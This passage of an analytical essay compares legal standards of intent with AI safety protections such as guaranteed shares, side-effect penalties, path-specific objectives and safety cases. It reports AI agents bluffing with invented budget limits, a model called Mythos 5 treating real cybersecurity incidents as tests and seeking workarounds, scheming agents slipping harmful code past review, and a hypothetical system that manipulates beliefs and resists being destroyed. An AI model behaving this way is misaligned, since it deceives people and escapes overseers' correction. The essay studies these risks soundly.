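The U.S. Supreme Court case *A. J. T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025) involves a standard between purpose and mere effect. A. J. T., a girl with a rare form of epilepsy, has so many seizures in the morning that she can't attend school before noon, but she can learn from then until about six in the evening. Her first schools arranged evening lessons, but when her family moved to Minnesota in 2015, the new school district refused. She got 4.25 hours of teaching a day while other pupils got 6.5, and in 2018 the district proposed to cut her hours further.

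Her parents won a case under special education law. The judge found that the district had kept changing its reasons, and that its real concern was to keep to the staff's regular hours. So the school seems to have put its timetable ahead of her education, but nothing suggests that anyone there wanted her to learn less.

The parents then sought damages for disability discrimination. A federal appeals court accepted that the district might have been negligent "or even deliberately indifferent", but ruled that pupils suing over their schooling had to prove "bad faith or gross misjudgment". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement, holding that schoolchildren need only meet the same standards as other disabled people.

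In most federal courts, a disabled plaintiff can get an order to end a violation without proving intent. To get damages, the plaintiff has to prove intentional discrimination, but most appeals courts accept deliberate indifference as enough. A defendant is deliberately indifferent if it disregards a "strong likelihood" that its conduct will violate someone's federal rights, even if it feels no ill will.

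In these cases, then, disregard counts as intent. But deliberate indifference is narrower in one way than giving someone's welfare no weight, because a defendant can disregard only a likelihood that it knows about. A school that never thought about disabled pupils would not be deliberately indifferent to them. The legal term is wider in another way, because it concerns rights rather than welfare. A head teacher could be fond of A. J. T., worry about her and still be deliberately indifferent by refusing lessons that the law very probably required.

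The Court left open whether plaintiffs should have to prove bad faith in all such cases, in schools and elsewhere. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court, the concurring opinions suggest a stark division. Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh took the district's arguments seriously. One is that section 504 works like a contract, in which states accept conditions in return for federal money, and that a state can't have agreed to pay for unintended discrimination unless Congress said so clearly. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson argued against requiring intent.

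### The criminal scale, and murder by indifference

Criminal law distinguishes more states of mind. The Model Penal Code, which American legal scholars drew up in 1962 and many states have partly adopted, defines four. Suppose an operator cuts off power to the clinic, several patients die, and the operator has no defence, such as having prevented something worse.

| State of mind | Meaning | The operator | Crime under the Code |
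|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aiming at the result | Wants the patients dead, either for its own sake or as a means | Murder |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | Is practically certain that they will die, and wants the power for the factory | Murder |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Knows that the clinic's generator may well fail, and cuts the power anyway | Manslaughter, or sometimes murder |
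| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have noticed it | Never asks what the building is | Negligent homicide |

The Code treats malice and harm used as a means alike, since both count as purpose. It also punishes killing as a disregarded side effect as murder if the killer was practically certain that people would die. Taking a risk with people's lives can be murder too, graded the same as deliberate killing, if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life", such as when someone fires into a house full of people without caring whether anyone gets hit. Foot's merchants, who knowingly sold poisonous oil, could be guilty of murder on either ground, practical certainty or extreme indifference.

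The jury infers extreme indifference in this sense from the size of the risk and the reason for taking it. This is different from asking whether someone gave other people zero weight. A driver who cares nothing for pedestrians but drives carefully to protect the car commits no crime, while a driver who cares about them a little but races through a crowded market could be guilty of murder if someone died.

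Civil law has similar rules. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just before a woman sat down, and she fell and broke her hip. The Washington Supreme Court held that he had the intent required for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, whether or not he wanted her to fall. In American defamation law, a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means only that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A reporter who publishes a false story about a senator can therefore act with actual malice even if they admire the senator, and loathing the senator isn't enough on its own.

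These rules treat indifference like intent only when the person knew of the harm or a serious risk of it. A victim of harm that nobody noticed usually has to rely on a rule about negligence or effects.

### Should the law require proof of intent?

A disparate-impact rule judges a policy by its effects, usually in stages. The plaintiff first shows that the policy harms a protected group much more than others. The defendant must then justify the policy, and can still lose if a less harmful one would have served the same purpose. The appeals court in Tennessee's case would have applied such a rule, requiring the state to explain why it couldn't save the money some other way.

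The main argument for rules that don't require intent is that they cover thoughtless harm. They also encourage organisations to look for it. If liability depends on intent, a hospital that never checks which patients its software turns away can truthfully say that it didn't know, while a hospital that does check creates evidence against itself. Plaintiffs can also prove their case more easily without having to show intent, because they can count the patients affected but can seldom find out what a committee intended.

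On the other side, almost every rule affects some groups more than others, and most of these differences are nobody's fault. In Feeney's case, the U.S. Supreme Court thought legislatures rather than courts should weigh such effects. Critics also say organisations will treat people differently by race or sex to make their figures look even. A moral objection is that discrimination is a serious accusation to make against somebody who never meant to discriminate.

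The objection about workload in *Choate* is weaker when software makes the decisions. Tennessee's officials would have had to commission a new study for each proposal, but a hospital can run two scoring rules on last year's patients and compare who gets help under each. The hospital would still have to decide which groups to compare and how to measure need, and Tennessee's figures show that even the choice between comparing groups by difference or by ratio can change the answer.

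Federal policy has moved sharply towards requiring proof of intent. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that agencies could write regulations against unjustified discriminatory effects, known as disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing these rules, on the ground that they push employers towards racial balancing. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed them from its Title VI regulations, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed to remove its regulations on discriminatory effects.

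An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue over it. But private individuals have not been able to sue under Title VI's effects-based regulations since 2001, so if the government stops enforcing them, nobody else can. An unintended racial disparity caused by a hospital's allocation software is therefore now less likely to lead to a federal case.

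### Applying intent to AI

A company might escape liability by leaving its decisions to software, if liability depends on intent and software has none. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two rules to prevent this. First, where the law requires an intention, it should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Second, where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, the people who design, maintain and use the program should have to meet a standard of reasonable care. Liability would fall on these people rather than on the program.

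This would be stricter than the law is with people. Ayres and Balkin justify the difference by arguing that courts consider a person's state of mind mainly to protect freedom. People who fear that a court might misjudge them may keep valuable ideas to themselves. American courts therefore require actual malice in defamation cases and, in criminal threat cases, proof that the accused understood that the words would frighten people. A program has no freedom to protect, and it won't censor itself out of fear.

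Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes and it invents some. Ayres and Balkin would compare the chatbot to a defective product, not to a careless journalist. A court would ask whether its designers had chosen the training data carefully, tested the system, filtered its output and warned users. The user's state of mind would still matter, because someone who prompted the chatbot for damaging claims about a public figure, without caring whether they were true, would have acted with actual malice.

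One objection is that the people who make and use the program still fear liability. Ayres and Balkin answer that a standard of reasonable care is flexible enough to allow useful innovation. That may be true for a large company with a legal department, but a small publisher might decide it is safer not to use the program.

Ayres and Balkin's presumption also resembles the argument that Helen Feeney lost. She argued from the old principle that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and the Court refused to treat it as proof of purpose. If the presumption applied to equal protection, a state that ranked job applicants with a program that foreseeably placed most women below most men would be discriminating intentionally, although its legislature could lawfully have passed a law with the same effect. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright,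 where this conflict doesn't arise.

#### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, an article from 2026, describe the view that AI can't have intentions because it has no mental states as "metaphysical denial", and cite Ayres and Balkin as an example. They argue that legal intent was never simply a report on somebody's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said that he had been joking. The court held him to it, because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent. So a judge should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular area of law. Gervais and Nay suggest considering

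- how far the system chose its own methods;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- whether it operated somewhere risky, such as in health care or with children.

They ran two experiments to show that current systems behave in ways that courts would take as signs of intent in a person. In one, an AI agent had to build server software while the researchers disrupted its work, for example by removing files it needed or blocking its permissions. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they often bluffed, for instance by inventing budget limits that were not in their instructions.

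The server experiment shows that the agent pursued its task persistently. It doesn't show how the agent would treat people who got in the way, or whether, like Foot's judge, it would try again if a harm failed to happen. The bluffing is more relevant, because misleading the other side was a means to a better deal. Gervais and Nay report that another AI system, Claude Code, ran the experiments and did the first evaluation of the results with little human guidance, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the experiments.

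The fourth item on their list is odd as evidence, because a scheduler's unexplained decision to cut off the clinic is no reason to think it aimed at the deaths. But the lack of an explanation could justify making the utility prove that it took proper care, since it chose a system it couldn't explain.

#### Where the two proposals conflict

Both proposals hold people responsible, and neither treats AI as a legal person. Ayres and Balkin are also willing to attribute intent to a program when a law requires it, so "denial" overstates the disagreement. But they would presume intent from foreseeable consequences alone, whether the system is a simple sorting program or an autonomous agent. Gervais and Nay would consider how the system behaved and which legal question was at issue, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a prosecution.

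Their disagreement matters more when the law requires recklessness. Suppose a utility installs the scheduler without testing it. Nobody there realises that it might cut off a clinic, although a reasonable company would have found out. Under Ayres and Balkin's rule, carelessness would be enough for liability, even where a human dispatcher would be liable only for recklessness. Gervais and Nay would still require that somebody was actually aware of the risk before a court could convict anyone of recklessness, and would leave most other cases to civil claims and regulators.

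They add that managers who deliberately avoid finding out how a system behaves may count as knowing. As evidence about AI agents accumulates, companies also have a harder time saying that they had no idea what those agents might do. An email exchange in which an engineer asked for a test and a manager refused could therefore decide a prosecution under Gervais and Nay's approach, whereas under Ayres and Balkin's the failure to test might be enough on its own.

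## Which protections work against which kind of harm

A court can compensate the patients' families, but only after the power has gone off. Engineers and regulators can act earlier, by restricting what a scheduler may do or by changing what it scores. The examples below use the scheduler with 10 units of power, each of which makes 3 widgets at the factory or saves 1 life at the clinic. It comes in four versions:

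- The uninformed scheduler has no data on patients.
- The indifferent scheduler forecasts deaths but gives them no weight.
- The profiting scheduler gains the equivalent of 5 widgets from each death, because frightened customers pay extra for a guaranteed supply.
- The malicious scheduler gives each life a weight of −1.

Without any protection, all four send everything to the factory.

### Guaranteed minimum shares

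The city could order that the clinic always gets at least 4 units, even if this lowers the score. Each scheduler then sends the other 6 units to the factory, and 4 patients live. Even the uninformed scheduler can follow the rule, because all it needs is the clinic's meter number. But somebody first has to know that the meter matters. During the Texas freeze of 2021, most of the gas facilities that federal investigators surveyed were not on the list of critical customers.

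The clinic gets no more than its guaranteed share as long as the factory can use the rest. An optimiser lets an attribute its proxy omits fall to its minimum, and a guarantee only raises that minimum. Guarantees can also add up to more than the supply. If three clinics each have a right to 4 units and there are fewer than 12, someone still has to decide which of them gets less than its guarantee.

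A daily quota of power also wouldn't fully protect patients, because a scheduler could meet it by sending the clinic all its power in the morning and none at night. The indifferent scheduler would do this only if the factory ran better at night, but the malicious and profiting schedulers would have a reason to do it anyway. The city could then require a continuous supply, and after that a steady voltage, but it would have to think of each loophole before the scheduler found it.

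### Adding welfare to the objective

If the city adds a positive weight for each life to the score, the scheduler may save people whom no guarantee covers. The added weight has to exceed what the scheduler gains by taking one unit from the clinic. That gain is 3 for the indifferent scheduler, 4 for the malicious one (3 widgets plus 1 for the death) and 8 for the profiting one. A weight of 1,000 would be more than enough for all three, but not enough for a scheduler with a hidden weight of −1,000. Engineers who don't know about the hidden weight can't tell how much to add.

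Weighting deaths, however heavily, doesn't help with the uninformed scheduler, because it never forecasts any. Adding data on patients to the scheduler has to come first. The manufacturer of the cost-based care program had to make this kind of change when it tried a label that included predicted health.

When a protection depends on a number, such as the criticality values used in load shedding, whoever controls the number also controls the protection. Any measure of welfare is also a proxy, so a score that counts survivors does not reward the scheduler for relieving pain.

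### Penalties for side effects

A weight protects only what the designers thought to list. Several researchers have looked for a general penalty that would also protect things nobody listed. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), as summarised by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, penalise an AI for making the world very different from how it would have been if the AI had never existed. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) penalise an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Turner and colleagues (2020) penalise an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

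Suppose the clinic already has 4 units, which keep 4 patients alive. The scheduler gets a penalty of 4.5 for each living patient above or below the number there would have been if it had done nothing.

| Scheduler | Gain from taking one unit | Gain after the penalty | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 3 | −1.5 | Leaves the unit |
| Malicious | 4 | −0.5 | Leaves the unit |
| Profiting | 8 | 3.5 | Takes the unit |

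The penalty works against these three like a weight on lives, and it fails when the system gains enough from the harm. It can be more useful with the uninformed scheduler, because the city could apply it to changes in supply at any meter. This would protect the clinic even though the program has no information about clinics, but it would give an illuminated billboard the same protection.

A penalty on every change also discourages rescues. Suppose the factory has a unit to spare and a fifth patient will die without it. A caring scheduler with a weight of +2 would gain 2 by saving the patient but lose 4.5 for changing the outcome, so it would leave the unit unused. A penalty only on losses would avoid this, but its effect would still depend heavily on what "doing nothing" means. If an idle scheduler would leave all the power at the factory, the clinic's deaths are part of the baseline and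 incur no penalty.

### Freezing the rest, or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies for a proxy that omits some of what people value. In the first, the proxy is people's whole utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, and the robot must leave those attributes unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in people's utility.

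In the recommender example, the system again starts with ad revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The squares of these four values already add up to the limit of 100. If diversity and well-being have to stay at 7, the system can't raise revenue without lowering engagement quality, and no such trade would increase the total. The system therefore leaves all four values where they are, which causes no harm but also brings no benefit.

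The second remedy is for people to keep changing the proxy, at each step choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which add the most utility for a given amount of resources. In this example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 1/2 for revenue and engagement at the start and 1/14 for diversity and well-being. So the designers were right to begin with revenue and engagement. If the system takes equally from the other two, all four attributes reach 5, with a sensitivity of 1/10 each. The designers should then stop, because their utility is 20, the highest possible.

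Combining the remedies is safer. In each round, people put only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and freeze the others. Here the first round could trade well-being for revenue until both are at 5, and the second could do the same with diversity and engagement, reaching the optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best outcome, given some assumptions about the shape of the utility and cost functions.

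Updating can even deal with unrepresented harm, because people may notice damage that the program doesn't model. For this to work, the robot must change the world slowly enough for people to notice the damage and react in time, and it must not interfere with the updates. A profiting scheduler would have a reason to interfere, since it would lose income if people learned about the deaths and changed its score.

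The guarantee for updating alone also assumes an efficient robot, which disturbs an attribute only when doing so helps increase the proxy. This assumption is reasonable for many indifferent systems but not for a malicious one.

### Removing the incentive to influence people

Some things are hard to put in any objective. Nobody could write down the correct political opinions for a recommender's users, and most people would object to an attempt. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing any incentive for the system to change such things. It builds on work by Everitt and colleagues showing that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a causal chain runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

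In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The researchers train their agent to evaluate each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Under that assumption the short route earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one.

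A penalty of 11 for pushing would also have worked, since the short way would have been worth 10 − 11 = −1. The method is meant for cases where nobody can work out the right penalty.

The method does not prevent side effects. Suppose the long path is narrow, and the agent will knock a cyclist into the river on the way. The fall doesn't help the agent reach the ice cream. Its calculation treats the cyclist as still riding along, so the fall doesn't lower its score, and it carries on. The method removes from the calculation the chain from the action through the person to the reward. Harm as a means requires that whole chain, but a side effect requires only the link from the action to the person, which still exists in the real world. If somebody falls into the river for another reason, the agent takes the short way past them, and nothing in its objective would make it stop to help.

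Applying the method to the patients' survival would make both the profiting and the malicious scheduler indifferent. Income from deaths and the weight of −1 would no longer affect their choices, but they would still take the clinic's power to make 3 widgets. The method would also make a caring scheduler with a weight of 1,000 indifferent. It therefore suits things we don't want a system to aim at, such as people's opinions, but is a bad choice for things we want it to protect.

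Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing a system's incentive to influence people is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare cases that meet this condition to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Their simulated recommender did not meet it, because users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. Outside a simulation, designers would also struggle to measure the effects that the method depends on.

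### Rewarding a system for preserving human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, would reward a system for how much people are able to do, so that it doesn't have to find out what each of them wants. The system estimates how likely a person would be to achieve each of many possible goals, with a discount for delay, and combines these estimates into a measure of the person's power in bits. Someone who is sure to achieve whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit.

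The system then combines everyone's power at a given moment into a score:

P = −log₂ (sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × that person's power)),

where a higher ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. Suppose that ξ is 1, two people share 4 units of electricity, and each unit gives its owner 1 bit. An equal split scores −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. Giving everything to one person scores −log₂(1/16 + 1), or about −0.09.

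Heitzig and Potham therefore predict that the system would generally divide resources equally, except when returns increase steeply. For example, if each person has a machine that needs all 4 units to work and then provides 4 bits, an equal split scores −log₂(1 + 1) = −1, and the system would instead give everything to one person. They argue for this prediction informally and have not yet tested it with real people.

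The score also works like a guaranteed minimum. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people can make up for taking away one person's only bit. This protects a person from being sacrificed for one other person when ξ = 1, and for about a million when ξ = 20. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong protection may seem extreme.

This score measures the options left to people, whereas the penalties of Krakovna and Turner measure which options an action closes off for the agent. It therefore counts side effects that nobody listed, as long as the system's model of the world includes the options that people lose. It doesn't count pain that leaves someone's options intact.

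The system could still harm people as a means to an end. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would reduce what they could achieve. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently.

The list of people also has to stay fixed. Each person on it adds a positive number to the sum, and the score falls as the sum rises. If a later version dropped the dead from the list, a death would raise the score, other things being equal.

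Heitzig and Potham suggest, as a precaution, making the system assume that it might at any time start acting at random or even minimising human power. It would then have a reason not to let people become dependent on it.

### Training a model to care

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) explains why Anthropic generally prefers to give its Claude models good values and judgement rather than strict rules. Rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they can't cover every situation. Training on narrow rules may also teach a model something unintended about itself. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this wasn't in the user's interest, Claude might learn that it cares more about avoiding blame than about the user.

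Values could help with unrepresented harm in a way that a fixed score can't. A model that cared about people might ask what a one-megawatt load was before switching it off. But Anthropic can't yet verify what its models value, so it also asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when they are confident that they are right. Askell and colleagues defend this by comparing four cases:

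| | The model accepts oversight | The model resists oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose a little of the good it could do | Things may go well, but only by luck |
| Bad values | People can correct it before a disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Claude's constitution includes a commitment not to undermine human oversight, which is meant to hold even if Claude rejects the argument for it. This commitment protects against bad values of any kind, indifferent or malicious, but only if the overseers are trustworthy. For that reason, the constitution lets Claude refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, as long as it doesn't lie to its overseers or sabotage their efforts to stop it.

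Evidence on whether such training works is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results in separate audits.

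Jack Lindsey is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who also saw some training fail to carry over. Together, the findings suggest that a good score on a particular kind of dilemma is weak evidence that a model will care about people in a new situation.

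Claude's constitution describes it as prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real, even when Claude suspects a test. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 behaved as if they were not real. The constitution covers general-access models, so it may not have applied to Mythos 5 in full, but the case shows how a model can use reasoning to set aside a concern for real victims.

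A system that cares about people may still harm them if its idea of what is good for them is slightly wrong. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* describes language models' nuanced grasp of human values as welcome, but questions whether their concepts match ours precisely enough to stay reliable under strong optimisation. Similarly, a scheduler that values both widgets and lives can still let everyone die if it gives lives too little weight relative to widgets.

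### The protections compared

| Protection | Unrepresented harm | Disregarded side effect | Harm as a means | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum share | Works if people know whom to list | Works up to the guaranteed amount | Works until another harm pays | Works until the system finds a loophole |
| Welfare in the objective | Fails until the system has data | Works if the weight is high enough | Needs a higher weight | Has to outweigh a hidden negative weight |
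| Penalty for side effects | Can work if it covers something the victims rely on | Works if the penalty exceeds the gain | Needs a higher penalty | Has to outweigh the value of the harm itself |
| Updating the proxy | Works if people notice the harm | Works if people react in time | The system may hide the harm | The guarantee fails |
| Removing the incentive | No effect | No effect | Works for the chosen variable | Turns malice into indifference |
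| Preserving human power | Works if the model includes the lost options | Counts lost options | Allows some manipulation | Contains no malice unless someone reverses the sign |
| Training a model to care | May prompt it to ask questions | Works if the training carries over | Works if the training carries over | Hard to verify |

Two of these protections can leave the system's motive unchanged. A guaranteed share restricts the system's choices, and updating relies on people to correct the system. The others change the motive, so they depend more on engineers understanding it.

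### A safety case with a separate branch for malice

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops one for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write some of its product code. The case has to show that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, such as a death, over the next three months.

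The case divides this allowance equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that doesn't, at 1 in 20,000 each. It splits the second half equally between mistakes and scheming, where scheming means that the agent intentionally and covertly pursues a goal RobotCorp doesn't want. "Malice" here refers only to people, so harm from an AI that secretly wanted to hurt someone would fall in the second half. Harm from an indifferent agent that openly pursued a bad proxy would presumably count as a mistake.

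The three allowances can be added only if each possible accident belongs to exactly one branch. When an accident has several causes, the case assigns it to the branch of the dominant cause. Barrett and colleagues are unsure of this rule because nobody has tested it on such accidents.

Some cases could involve both human malice and AI scheming. An employee with a grudge might switch off a check, and the agent might then slip harmful code into a robot. The team working on human malice could assume that code review would catch the code, while the team working on scheming could assume that the check was on. Both teams might meet their targets on paper, yet the accident could be much more likely than either had estimated. Barrett and colleagues also compared the case with official British guidance on employees who betray their organisation. They concluded that people and AI working together can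 cause harm, sometimes without the people realising it, and that an outsider might manipulate either.

Some of RobotCorp's planned protections would work in a mixed case. Physical limits would restrict what the robot can do regardless of its code, so they would apply whether a fault came from scheming or a mistake. RobotCorp bases its code review on the assumption that the author is hostile, writes code as well as the company's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over many small changes. The company hasn't built or tested most of these controls yet, so the case supports only a decision to keep developing them.

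### Should protections ignore motive?

One argument for ignoring motive is that patients die whichever scheduler cuts them off, and equal harm should be met with equal protection. Engineers often can't identify the motive, because a flipped sign on the weight given to lives may have no visible effect until there is a surplus. An indifferent scheduler can also start using deaths for profit once they bring in money, although its weight on lives is still zero. RobotCorp's reviewers assume the worst for similar reasons. If the agent turns out to be merely careless, they will have wasted some effort.

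A barrier that is excellent against indifference may be almost useless against malice. Suppose there are 100 ways to cut off the clinic, and each independently has a 5% chance of also being profitable. With no barriers, an indifferent scheduler that checks them all will almost certainly find a profitable one. If engineers block 99 of them, the chance falls to 5%. A determined malicious scheduler will look for the remaining way and use it whether or not it is profitable.

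Farquhar and colleagues draw a similar distinction from computer security. Requiring users to type "Delete my_repo" before a program deletes their files protects against accidents but not attackers, while requiring a password protects against both.

Stronger protection usually takes more effort, as methods for tracing harmful AI agents illustrate. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting distinctive content where an agent will read it, so that the company hosting the agent's model can search its logs and identify the account. If the agent's owner means no harm, an unusual reference number is enough. An owner who wants to avoid detection could filter the number out, so investigators have to build the signal into information the agent needs for its task. The paper therefore treats the owner's intent as the main factor in choosing a method.

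When resources are scarce, spending on protection against malice can itself harm people. A hospital that guards against sabotage by its own scheduler may have to spend money that could have bought another ventilator. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worst case is the extreme example, a robot that might ruin anything for a tiny gain. People can be safe from it only by switching it off and doing without its help.

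The difference between indifferent and malicious systems can also shrink. An indifferent system looks for whatever helps it reach its goal, including gaps in any barrier that blocks the way. Even when Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its target was real, the model sometimes looked for another way to finish its task. The more an indifferent system stands to gain, and the better it is at searching, the more closely the barriers against it need to match those used against malicious systems.

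A cheap barrier that blocks the harm directly is therefore worth having whatever the motive. Knowing the motive is more useful when people decide how hard to look for the remaining gaps. A clinic manager can buy a diesel generator without knowing which of the four schedulers runs the grid, because the generator will keep the patients alive under any of them. But if the generator has an internet connection for remote maintenance, the manager needs to know whether the scheduler would have a reason to look for that connection.
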